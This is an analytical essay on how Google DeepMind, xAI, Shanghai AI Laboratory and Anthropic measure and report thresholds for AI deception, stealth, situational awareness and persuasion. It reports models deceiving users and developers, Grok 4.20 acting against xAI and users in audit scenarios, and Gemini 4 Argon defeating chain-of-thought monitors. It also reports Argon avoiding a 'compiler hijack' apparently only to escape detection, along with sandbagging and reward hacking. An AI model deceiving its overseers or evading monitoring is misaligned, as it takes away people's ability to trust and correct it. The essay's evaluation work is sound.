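Google DeepMind also assesses whether its models could deceive the people who run them. In November 2025 it concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the relevant level, but eleven months later it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching it. The scores count solved challenges, which makes them easier to understand than an odds ratio, but neither the November report nor the February card states how many challenges a model would have to solve to change the verdict.

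The stealth tests measure whether a model can pursue a hidden goal without arousing suspicion, and the situational awareness tests measure whether it can work out and use facts about its own setup. Google DeepMind took both sets from a 2025 paper by Phuong and colleagues, who argued that a model would need basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions.

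### November 2025: 3 of 11 and 1 of 4

At the time, Google had two critical capability levels (CCLs) for this risk. A model would reach the first if it had enough stealth and situational awareness that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It would reach the second if that remained true even when Google monitored its outputs, including its written reasoning.

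Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Google DeepMind concluded that the model lacked the skills for the first level and therefore for the second. The company also noted that the model did not consistently beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and often scored lower.

A score of 3 out of 11 gives little information about a model's wider ability. If the 11 challenges were a random sample of all situations that call for situational awareness, the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's success rate would be about 6 to 61 percent. For a score of 1 out of 4, it would be about 1 to 81 percent. Even 30 out of 110, the same proportion as 3 out of 11, would give an interval of roughly 19 to 37 percent.

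Researchers wrote the challenges to cover particular skills rather than sampling them at random, so the true uncertainty could be larger or smaller than these intervals. It depends mostly on how well the challenges represent what a model would need to do outside the test, which no formula can estimate.

The intervals would matter much less if Google had defined its threshold as a number of these challenges solved. With a threshold of 8 out of 11, for example, Gemini 3 Pro would have been five short. Google gave the model 50 attempts at each challenge, enough to measure its success rate on each to within about 14 percentage points.

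Google's chapter on these tests doesn't state how many of the 50 attempts had to succeed for a challenge to count as solved. The eight unsolved challenges might include some where the model always failed and others where it succeeded fairly often, and those results would lie at very different distances from the threshold.

### Deceptive, but not capable enough

Outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", meaning that it sometimes misled users or developers about what it had done. Google DeepMind did not report how often this happened. Its own experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter such behaviour in real tasks, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

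The argument is reasonable, since a model that lies but is easily caught is mainly a nuisance. But it makes the safety conclusion depend heavily on the capability verdict, which rests on 15 challenges and an unstated pass mark. If a later model became good at stealth, Google would need a new reason to think its deception was harmless.

In other outside tests in November, Gemini 3 Pro was already better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, although it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage with several steps. Google's own stealth tests showed no such improvement.

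### February 2026: almost 100 percent on three challenges

Gemini 3.1 Pro was no better at stealth than Gemini 3 Pro but was clearly better at situational awareness. It succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no other model had solved consistently. Google DeepMind wrote that its performance on the other challenges was "inconsistent, and thus the model does not reach the alert threshold".

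The card gives no total to compare with 3 out of 11. If "solved" in November meant "solved consistently", the three new successes were not among Gemini 3 Pro's three. Gemini 3.1 Pro would then have solved at least 6 out of 11 if it also kept the old successes, but its total might still have been 3 if it had become unreliable on those.

Samadi proposes in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that an outside reader should be able to follow a system card from a measured behaviour to a safety claim. Readers can't do this with the February card because Google doesn't explain how much consistency the alert threshold required.

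Inconsistency is also less reassuring for situational awareness than for stealth. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of five has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If nobody notices the failures, one success may be enough. In stealth, a failure can expose the model, and a model that escapes detection four times out of five has only an 11 percent chance of escaping it ten times in a row. The inconsistent results in February seem to have been mainly in situational awareness.

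Google used a stricter rule for hacking, counting a challenge as solved after a single successful attempt. Under that rule, every situational awareness challenge that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved even occasionally would have counted. The difference may be justified, since a hacker can keep trying and use the attempt that works, but Google doesn't explain it in the model card.

### April 2026: the CCL becomes a TCL

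Two months later, Google DeepMind turned the first level into the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level (TCL). It barely changed the definition, replacing "work out" with "discover" in the description of the model's ability to learn details of its setting, and kept the phrase about undermining human control. But it now classed the risk as significant rather than severe, and reserved CCLs in this area for models that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

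The change made the level more consequential in one respect. The old CCLs for misalignment had no release criteria, but once a model reaches the TCL, Google must periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from its own use of the model. Before an external release or a high-risk internal one, it must judge either that safeguards have made the risk acceptable or that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. Google requires a safety case only for CCLs, not for the TCL.

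In November, Google treated a substantial propensity for deception as tolerable because the model lacked capability. The second of these routes reverses that argument by letting Google argue that a model with the capability lacks the propensity. A finding like November's would count against that claim.

The new framework defines alert thresholds only for CCLs. Google still uses early-warning tests to judge how close a model is to a TCL, but has not defined a point at which it must conclude that the model is close. The safety buffer argument from February relied on an alert threshold, so it no longer applies to this level. Google could reply that the TCL is itself an early warning for the more dangerous CCLs. That seems fair, but the TCL still has no published alert threshold.

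The old second level, for models that could undermine control even under monitoring, has no direct successor in the framework.

### October 2026: Argon

In September, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) still expressed confidence that the model was unlikely to reach any TCL or CCL. Google based this on the previous Flash model, which had reached none in testing, and on the new model not being materially more capable in these areas. The card gives no stealth or situational awareness scores.

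Argon followed about a month later. According to the summary Mowshowitz quoted, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching three thresholds, including the TCL.

| Model | Level or line | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | CCL | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Alert threshold for the CCL | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | TCL | Unlikely to reach it |
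| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | TCL | Cannot rule out approaching it |

Readers can't measure a trend from these verdicts. The September and October verdicts could both be true of the same model, because a model can approach a level without reaching it. Argon's step up in capability suggests a real change, but the verdicts alone don't show how large it was.

A model reaches the TCL when Google can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. In its October verdict, Google could not rule out that Argon was nearing this level, which is itself defined by what Google can't rule out. A model's distance from the TCL therefore depends partly on how good Google's evidence is, and better tests could increase that distance without any change in the model.

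Argon's safeguards include monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Google calls this one of its most effective techniques, and avoids training the model directly against the monitors so that it doesn't learn to hide its reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often defeat the monitoring when it has a reason to, although doing so worsens its performance on hard tasks.

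The loss of performance offers some protection, because serious sabotage is presumably a hard task. Still, the old second level concerned this kind of ability. In November, Google DeepMind had found 99.98 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts comprehensible, but this measured how the model normally writes and doesn't show whether it could hide its reasoning if it tried.

Evidence about propensity is also hard to interpret. Mowshowitz quotes Argon rejecting a "compiler hijack" because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The model made the right choice, but apparently to avoid detection by researchers, so this is weak evidence of what it would do if it did not expect to be observed.

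### Could a reader have foreseen it in February?

A careful reader of the February card could have guessed the direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro had become almost perfectly reliable on three challenges in three months, and Google said it based the verdict on inconsistency, which better models tend to overcome. The outside sabotage tests in November also suggested this direction.

The timing was much harder to predict, because Google had reported roughly the same stealth performance for the Gemini 2.5 models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to reach the level. Someone relying on those results could reasonably have expected the verdict to stay the same for another year.

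A stated distance to the alert threshold would have helped to decide between these views, because the February card is consistent with both. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 6 of the 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of the 4 stealth challenges. If the threshold had been 8 and 3, the model would have been two short on each, and the flat stealth results would have been a good reason to expect a delay. If the threshold had been 7 and 1, the model would already have met the stealth requirement and needed only one more situational awareness challenge, so the October verdict would have been no surprise.

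Even an exact distance to the threshold would not have made the forecast reliable, since the challenges differ in difficulty and a new model may solve several at once. It would have been more useful in October, when readers could have checked whether Argon had improved at stealth or whether Google had changed its standard when it replaced the CCL in April. Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the numbers, because Phuong and colleagues had already described the challenges in detail.

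### More pages, and scores without a scale

Mowshowitz's complaint about scores he couldn't interpret applied to the Argon report as a whole, not to the stealth results in particular. He also thought the report often focused on the wrong details and found its table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing".

The report's length is still an improvement on the February card, which dealt with misalignment in three sentences. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about four pages on the TCL assessment alone. A broader assessment of the risk of losing control of the model follows, including about three pages on that assessment's key assumptions. The report also assesses the model's alignment, including cheating and overreach. Critics can dispute a written assumption even without a numerical threshold, which they couldn't do with the word "inconsistent".

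But more results don't resolve Mowshowitz's complaint, which is about interpretation. A reader who sees how many challenges a model solved still needs to know what number would have worried Google, and why.

"Cannot rule out" is a better verdict than "not reached" when the evidence is weak, because it puts the burden on the company to show that the model is safe. Google also acted on it by adding safeguards before it had concluded that Argon had reached the TCL. The weak part of the verdict is "approaching", because the TCL has no alert threshold to define when a model starts to approach it. Google could therefore give the same verdict to a successor much better at stealth.

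## Published limits: xAI's dishonesty rate and Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, did publish a number that readers could compare with its scores. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a model have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", the honesty test by Ren and colleagues. Anyone could subtract a Grok model's score from 50 percent to get its distance to the threshold. A month earlier, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, had published a report that judged other companies' models against two lines for each risk.

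### How MASK counts a lie

MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own apparent beliefs when it has a reason to. In one example, the instructions make the model a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. In a separate conversation without the marketing role, the tester asks the same model the same question. The model has lied if it tells the tourist yes and the tester no.

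According to the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI calculates the dishonesty rate by dividing the number of lies by the number of all questions, including those where the model has no consistent belief. A model with a dishonesty rate of 43 percent and no consistent belief on 15 percent of the questions would have lied on 43 of every 85 questions where a lie was possible, or 51 percent. It would be below the limit of "1 out of 2" under xAI's method, but above it if the company excluded questions where the model has no consistent belief.

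xAI also calculates an honesty score by subtracting the dishonesty rate from 100 percent, which treats evasions as honesty. Ren and colleagues found that Grok 2, an older xAI model, lied in 63 percent of cases and was plainly honest in only 14 percent. By xAI's formula, its honesty score would be 37 percent.

### Seven scores against one limit

The table compares Grok models' dishonesty rates with the 50 percent limit. Each upper bound is the rate plus 1.645 standard errors, assuming 1,000 questions, the number given in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

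| Model | Dishonesty rate | Points below 50% | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 7 | 45.6% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | −21.9 | 74.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | 3 | 49.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | −13 | 65.5% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | 1 | 51.6% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | 4 | 48.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 23 | 29.3% |

Grok 4's standard error is about 1.6 points, so its 95 percent interval extends roughly 3 points either way. Sampling error therefore can't explain why its score is 7 points below the limit. The same is true of Grok 4.20, by a wide margin. xAI used a modified version of MASK for that model and may have changed the number of questions, but even with 500 questions the interval's upper bound would be only about 30 percent.

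Grading error could matter more. Ren and colleagues' automated grader disagreed with human labels on 13.6 percent of a sample. In the worst case, where every disagreement was a lie the grader missed, the true rate would be about 57 percent for Grok 4 and about 41 percent for Grok 4.20. This is unlikely, but it shows that Grok 4, at 7 points below xAI's limit, is under it only if the grader is fairly accurate. Grok 4.20, at 23 points below, would be under the limit even in the worst case.

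The scores for Grok 4.1 come from The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, which reported that honesty had declined since Grok 4. The rise in the dishonesty rate from 43 to 49 percent would be hard to interpret without xAI's published limit. The new model was one point from a score at which xAI had said it wouldn't deploy, close enough that sampling error alone put the result in doubt. If xAI had applied a safety margin of even 3 points, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 would have failed.

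### The limit is crossed within a week

Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, exceeded the limit by almost 22 points. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 26, six days after the framework. xAI released the model anyway, reporting the dishonesty rate without mentioning the limit.

xAI concluded that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It thought the high dishonesty rate might partly come from safety training that taught the model to answer every query that didn't show a clear intent to do harm, and it didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. It also rated the overall risk of losing control of the model as low because the model was weaker than Grok 4 in areas such as biology and hacking.

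The argument that a dishonest model is safe if it is weak has some merit. Google DeepMind made a similar argument for Gemini 3 Pro, judging that the model was sometimes deceptive but not capable enough for this to cause severe harm. But if weakness makes a dishonest model safe, the dishonesty rate doesn't decide whether xAI can release it, and xAI's framework made no exception for weaker models.

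The argument about coding is less convincing. The card says the model can serve as a general-purpose chat model. A coding agent also reads and edits files and runs commands, often faster than its user can check, so the user depends on honest reports of what it has done. If the worry is about losing control of AI systems, it seems strange to exempt an agent that can act on a computer.

Grok 4 Fast exceeded the limit when it ran without reasoning. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in its catalogue of AI models, reports a dishonesty rate of 47 percent with reasoning and 63 percent without. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) presents the ability to skip reasoning as a feature for applications that need quick answers. Microsoft suggests enabling reasoning and using prompts that ask for honesty, which leaves customers to bring the model back under xAI's limit.

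The framework doesn't specify whether every mode has to meet the limit. This matters because the modes were 16 points apart, more than twice Grok 4's distance to the threshold. Reasoning doesn't always lower the dishonesty rate. Grok 4.1's rate was 3 points higher with reasoning than without, although that difference could be due to chance.

These cases are the best evidence for publishing a limit. xAI's reports let readers see that it released a model over its own threshold and judge its reasons. If Google DeepMind released a model above an unpublished alert threshold and didn't mention it, nobody outside the company could tell from the score.

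### From a limit to an indicator

xAI kept the limit in December 2025, when it renamed the document the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* and updated it to comply with a new California law. In that version, xAI (2025) also wrote that the benefits of a release might conceivably outweigh the risks found by a particular benchmark. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking abilities that it might release only to trusted defenders. This is a sensible exception, but the wording is broad enough to cover many others, so exceeding 50 percent would not necessarily have stopped a release.

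In April 2026, xAI reported that Grok 4.20 had a dishonesty rate of 27 percent, compared with 43 percent for Grok 4. Although this was xAI's best result against its limit, the company didn't restate the limit, so readers had to find the December framework to learn that the model was 23 points below it.

The improvement over Grok 4 is much too large to be sampling error, but its size is uncertain because the test was modified. The card gives Grok 4 the same 43 percent that The Decoder had reported in November. xAI may have used the modified test all along, rerun Grok 4 on it and got the same result, or copied the score from the original test. The comparison would be unfair only in the last case, and xAI doesn't say which it was.

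The 27 percent also covers only one of Grok 4.20's two modes. xAI gives no dishonesty rate for the other, in which several agents work together on an answer, because MASK has to replace the model's instructions, and this interferes with the instructions of the individual agents. That is a real technical problem, but it left the multi-agent mode with no score to compare with the limit.

The framework that took effect two months later, on June 30, 2026, drops this limit and contains no numerical threshold for any risk. xAI (2026) promises to review "risk tiers" and to include "appropriate safety margins", but it doesn't define the tiers or give the size of the margins. It still lists deception among the behaviours it measures and trains against. Much of the new wording comes from the European Code of Practice, so the change brought xAI closer to a recognised standard, but it also removed the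 only figure that outsiders could use to check xAI's honesty results.

The later model cards use a different test and a different rule. In July, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published under the company's new trading name, gave a dishonesty rate of 0.67 percent and described it as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The score came from MASK-Rectified, a regraded version of MASK that no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role.

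There is a good case for the regrading, since a model told to act as a zoo's marketing assistant may be playing a part rather than trying to convince anyone that living mammoths exist. But MASK creates much of its pressure by giving models roles, so a generous grader could excuse most of the behaviour the test was meant to detect. The company hasn't published a score for Grok 4.20 on the new version or for Grok 4.5 on the old one, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 27 to 0.67 percent reflects a more honest model.

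If xAI had kept the 50 percent limit, Grok 4.5 would be more than 49 points below it. That margin would mean little, because xAI chose the limit for a test on which its models usually scored between 40 and 75 percent. A threshold has to change when the test does, and without a new one for the regraded test, readers can't tell how far the score is from an acceptable limit.

In August, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported a dishonesty rate of 1.90 percent on MASK, up from 0.67 percent for Grok 4.5. On about 1,000 questions, this would be a rise from roughly 7 lies to 19, which is probably more than chance. The exact number of questions is unclear because 0.67 percent of 1,000 isn't a whole number. The company doesn't discuss the increase, which may be harmless at such a low level, but the card gives no rate at which dishonesty would start to matter. Five days after publication,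 the company corrected the MASK result and several others, but its list of changes doesn't include the MASK figure from before the correction.

The same card states that Grok 4.6 is below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. The June framework has no figures for these thresholds, so readers can't check this claim either.

Grok 4.7 followed in September with a new, larger base model, which is a good reason to measure honesty again. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) covers coding, safeguards against hacking and resistance to jailbreaks, but gives no figure for dishonesty or manipulation.

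### Does the distance mean anything?

Even when xAI's limit was in force, it was a poor guide to the danger xAI had in mind, that people would lose control of AI. In the catastrophic case, a model with its own goals behaves well during testing so that its developer will deploy it. Such a model would try to pass MASK, and a more capable one would be more likely to succeed. xAI acknowledged part of this problem in its framework, writing that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test.

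Most lies in MASK occur because the model's instructions give it a role or a conclusion to defend, so the test measures whether the model puts helpfulness to the person in charge above honesty to the person it is talking to. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether the model would deceive the person in charge. xAI attributed Grok Code Fast 1's high score to training it to answer almost everything, which fits this reading. A model could also be perfectly honest and still have harmful goals.

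The limit was lenient. A model that lied on 499 of 1,000 questions would have met it, even if it also evaded others. xAI didn't explain why it chose one half. In early 2025, Ren and colleagues had measured a rate of 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a much stricter limit was achievable at the time.

The test still has some merits. Lying to users is bad even if it never leads to a catastrophe. MASK is public and cheap to run, so outsiders can check a developer's score, which they can't easily do with a study of hundreds of human participants. xAI also presented the limit as a starting point and planned to add thresholds based on other tests. That defence was reasonable in August 2025, but xAI repeated the same plan in December without adding another threshold for loss of control, and then dropped its existing one.

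xAI had better material for a threshold by April 2026. For Grok 4.20, xAI ran an automated audit in which another AI system built detailed scenarios and checked whether the model would act against the people it worked for. It acted against xAI in 4 percent of the relevant scenarios, down from 12 percent for Grok 4, and against users in 14 percent, down from 23. In 9 percent of the audit, the model said that it might be in a test, and xAI cautioned that it could also have noticed without saying so. These results are much closer to the feared danger than a false claim about mammoths, but xAI set no limit for any of them.

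So the 7 points for Grok 4 and the 23 for Grok 4.20 are fairly exact distances to a threshold that may not matter much. Google DeepMind's CCL for manipulation has the opposite problem. It describes a harm people care about but gives no way to measure how far a model is from it.

### Manipulation: 8 percent against Grok 3 Mini

xAI never published a threshold for persuasion. Its verdict on Grok 4.20 relies on MakeMeSay, OpenAI's codeword game. The model had up to 15 turns to get a version of Grok 3 Mini, a small older model with its reasoning turned off, to say the word. xAI reported that Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of games and Grok 4 won 13 percent. Since the model did poorly on what xAI calls "a particularly simple manipulation benchmark", the company didn't believe that it posed significant risks from advanced persuasion.

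The reasoning is sound if failure at an easy test implies failure at harder ones. But the company describes the threat as models that are superhuman at manipulating people's beliefs, and getting a small model to say a particular word is quite a different skill. A model might be bad at steering a conversation towards a codeword but very good at arguing for a policy or an investment.

The low score also raises doubts about elicitation. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 72 percent of its games in early 2025, against a different opponent. The model xAI tested is newer and generally more capable, but it won 8 percent. It may have faced a more suspicious opponent, or xAI's prompts may have failed to get it to play well. xAI could have checked by running an older model with a known score through the same setup.

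The results for successive models are also hard to interpret. Grok 4 had a win rate of 13 percent and Grok 4.20 had 8 percent, but VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate on the web* (2025) reported 0 percent for Grok 4.1, which came between them. Grok was the attacker, so this score shows only that it failed to manipulate its opponent, not that it could resist manipulation, as VentureBeat inferred. xAI doesn't state how many games it ran for Grok 4.20. With 100 games, the 95 percent interval for a win rate of 8 percent would be about 4 to 15 percent, which includes Grok 4's score.

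In its June 2026 framework, xAI names harmful manipulation as one of four main risks. It describes how it addresses the other three (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and hacking) but not how it addresses manipulation. The model cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, the next two models, contain no manipulation score.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's coloured zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory approaches the problem from the outside, because it mostly tests models that other organisations built. Its July 2025 report covered seven risks, including persuasion and strategic deception. For each, it used a red line, which marks an intolerable level of risk, and a yellow line, which gives early warning. The two lines create three zones:

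| Zone | Position | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Routine deployment with continued monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the lines | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red | Above the red line | Suspension of development, deployment or both |

The yellow line roughly corresponds to Google DeepMind's alert threshold, and the red line to a CCL. The scheme follows what the laboratory calls the AI-45° Law, the idea that safety should improve as fast as capability, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a chart of the two.

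No model crossed a red line in July 2025. For strategic deception, most models were in the green zone and some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. For persuasion, most were in the yellow zone because they were effective at influencing people. By contrast, since OpenAI stopped giving medium ratings, developers have generally placed their models below whatever warning line they used for persuasion.

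A model's zone shows which side of each line it falls on, but not how far it is from the line. A model in the yellow zone might be close to the green zone or close to the red one. The laboratory's summary of its findings defines the lines by the seriousness of the risk and the response it calls for, not by a score, so a reader of the summary can't subtract a model's score from the limit, as they could with xAI's.

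In the laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. In the abstract and introduction, they present their main findings as changes in capability and behaviour and don't mention the red and yellow lines.

For persuasion, they had ten of the newer models try to change other models' opinions in conversation, and found that recent reasoning models were significantly better at this than earlier generations. Success against another model is only indirect evidence of the ability to persuade people. But if recent models are also better at persuading people, the successors of models that were in the yellow zone in July 2025 are closer to the red line.

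Liu and colleagues also tested a training method for reducing the danger, which cut opinion-shift scores by up to 62.36 percent without harming general abilities. The method makes a model harder to persuade, which could be useful where AI agents negotiate with each other or one agent tries to talk another out of its instructions. But it doesn't make the model less persuasive, so it doesn't protect people who talk to the model and shouldn't move it back towards the green zone for its influence on them.

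The deception tests include one for sandbagging and one much like MASK, which looks for statements that contradict a model's beliefs. In a new experiment, further training on data that was 1 to 5 percent flawed was enough to make models dishonest on unrelated subjects. Reducing the share of flawed examples helped only slightly.

This finding matters for any deception threshold because a developer measures the dishonesty rate of the model it releases, but customers often train models further on their own data, and a few percent of bad examples could unintentionally raise the rate. Seven of the 13 models in the update are open, so anyone can download and retrain them. For those models, a distance to the threshold should allow for retraining as well as better prompts.

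### Who sets the line

xAI chose its own limit for its own models, which gave it an incentive to pick one that they could meet. That makes it more surprising that it released a model over the limit within a week. It apparently set the limit without checking it against every product it was about to release, or didn't regard it as binding.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has less reason than xAI to be lenient, because a yellow rating for OpenAI or Google does it no harm. None of its own Intern models is among the 13 in the February update. The laboratory also drew on a wider range of evidence than xAI, with several experiments for each kind of deception and, for persuasion, effects on both people and models.

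Shanghai AI Laboratory's scheme calls for suspending a model in the red zone, but the laboratory is independent of developers such as Google and xAI and can't suspend their models. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, which calls for controlled deployment, but their developers had no obligation to change anything. xAI had the power to enforce its own limit and chose not to.

The laboratory's yellow line and Google DeepMind's alert threshold are both meant to give early warning of dangerous persuasion, but they also seem to be set at different levels. In July 2025, most of the models the laboratory tested had crossed its line. In November, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not come near its threshold. The laboratory's line may be too low to be useful, since a warning that applies to most models doesn't help developers identify which ones to worry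 about. Google DeepMind's threshold could equally be too high. If each line had a published score on a shared test, researchers could at least find out how far apart the two are.

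## Anthropic: no persuasion threshold, and a low-risk verdict reviewed by METR

Anthropic's main safety policy has no threshold for persuasion, so readers can't calculate how far any Claude model is from one. For misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend and perhaps deceives people to do so, Anthropic gives a long argument and then describes the overall risk in words, which in August 2026 was "low". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has checked several of these arguments, partly against evidence that isn't public.

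### Persuasion is outside the main policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) lists four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns opportunities for high-stakes sabotage by AI systems, and one concerns automated research. Two more versions followed by the end of May, but persuasion doesn't appear in Anthropic's log of changes for either. In July, Anthropic still described the thresholds as covering weapons, misalignment and automated research.

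A year earlier, Anthropic had explained in a footnote to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) why it left persuasion out. It recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but thought the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". The policy also listed capabilities that Anthropic would investigate without yet setting a threshold, but the list included only hacking, not persuasion.

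Version 3.1 drops the footnote. In that version, Anthropic writes that it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its usage policy and societal impacts research address other concerns.

The 2025 reason was fair then but is weaker now, because experiments with tens of thousands of people have since measured how prompts, training and subject matter change a model's persuasiveness. Researchers still don't know how a shift in opinion would lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind faced the same uncertainty and adopted an exploratory CCL, which at least committed it to testing for manipulation and reaching a verdict.

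Anthropic has a second rulebook, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's AI safety law and other regulations. The risks listed in its December 2025 announcement didn't include manipulation. By July 2026, Anthropic's summary of the framework included "harmful manipulation" and a tiered system for evaluating capabilities. Anthropic therefore seems to have manipulation tiers, but the summary doesn't define them or place any model in one.

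Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework is a weaker alternative to the main policy, with no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. On manipulation, at least, the compliance framework is broader than the main policy.

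### What the system cards measure

Anthropic's system cards cover many behaviours related to deception. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes an alignment assessment with tests of sabotage ability, reward hacking (when the model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it) and evaluation awareness (when it recognises that it is being tested). The card assesses honesty separately.

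Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports evaluations under the main policy for chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. Anthropic concludes overall that Opus 4.8 "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable model. This compares Opus 4.8 with another model rather than with a threshold, so it is only as reassuring as the evidence about that stronger model, as is true of Google's verdicts on its Flash models.

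Anthropic came closest to testing severe manipulation with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it initially offered only to selected partners. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes the test, in which the model had to run an influence operation from start to finish on a simulated social media platform, despite moderation and opposition from other accounts. One scenario was a fake grassroots campaign to suppress voting. Anthropic used a version of the model with less harmlessness training, so that refusals wouldn't hide what it could do.

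This test is closer to the real threat than OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, which left out distribution, but a simulated platform can't show whether real voters would stay at home. The main policy also has no threshold for persuasion, so no success rate on this test could show how close Mythos Preview was to needing extra safeguards under that policy.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its first risk report on misalignment in October 2025, as practice for obligations it might have later. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would take misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". They relied mostly on evidence available by August 20. Anthropic (2025) removed some text from the public version because it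 was commercially sensitive or could help people misuse the models.

Version 3.0 of the policy made risk reports a requirement in February 2026. Anthropic now promises one every three to six months, covering its threat models, evidence and safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes its case on misalignment through numbered claims. The first covers what to expect before any testing, given experience with earlier models, training incentives and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model. The second covers the alignment assessment, in which Anthropic found some limited, context-dependent misalignment but no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. Numbered claims have an advantage over a phrase like "did not near alert thresholds" because a critic can accept one claim and dispute another.

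The next report, published in August, covered the period up to mid-July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it ran to 186 pages and raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so choosing the higher rating was cautious. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave the company credit for disclosing problems it could have kept to itself.

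But neither rating has a number attached, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk rose by half or tenfold. The policy also doesn't set a level of risk at which Anthropic must stop, so there is no fixed threshold from which to measure the distance. The company weighs the risk against the benefits, and a risk that it accepts for a very useful model might be too high for a less useful one.

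### METR agrees that the risk is low

METR published its review of the August report's misalignment section on October 20, 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

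METR could doubt much of Anthropic's argument and still accept the low-risk verdict because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind had reasoned similarly about Gemini 3 Pro.

A low-risk verdict that depends on a model's limited capabilities needs revising as models improve, and those limits are getting harder to demonstrate. In February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. By August, ai.rud.is notes, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to measure further progress. Research ability isn't the same as the ability to sabotage a company unnoticed, but a model that is much better at research will probably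 be better at covert sabotage too.

METR had raised this doubt about detection before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but warned that the tests could miss some misaligned reasoning. When METR (2026) reviewed a separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it disagreed mainly over how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since the model might behave better when it recognised a test.

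### How much can a "low" verdict tell us?

Sensitivity is the probability that a test detects a problem when one exists. If a method would probably return "low" even when the risk was high, a "low" result is weak evidence of low risk.

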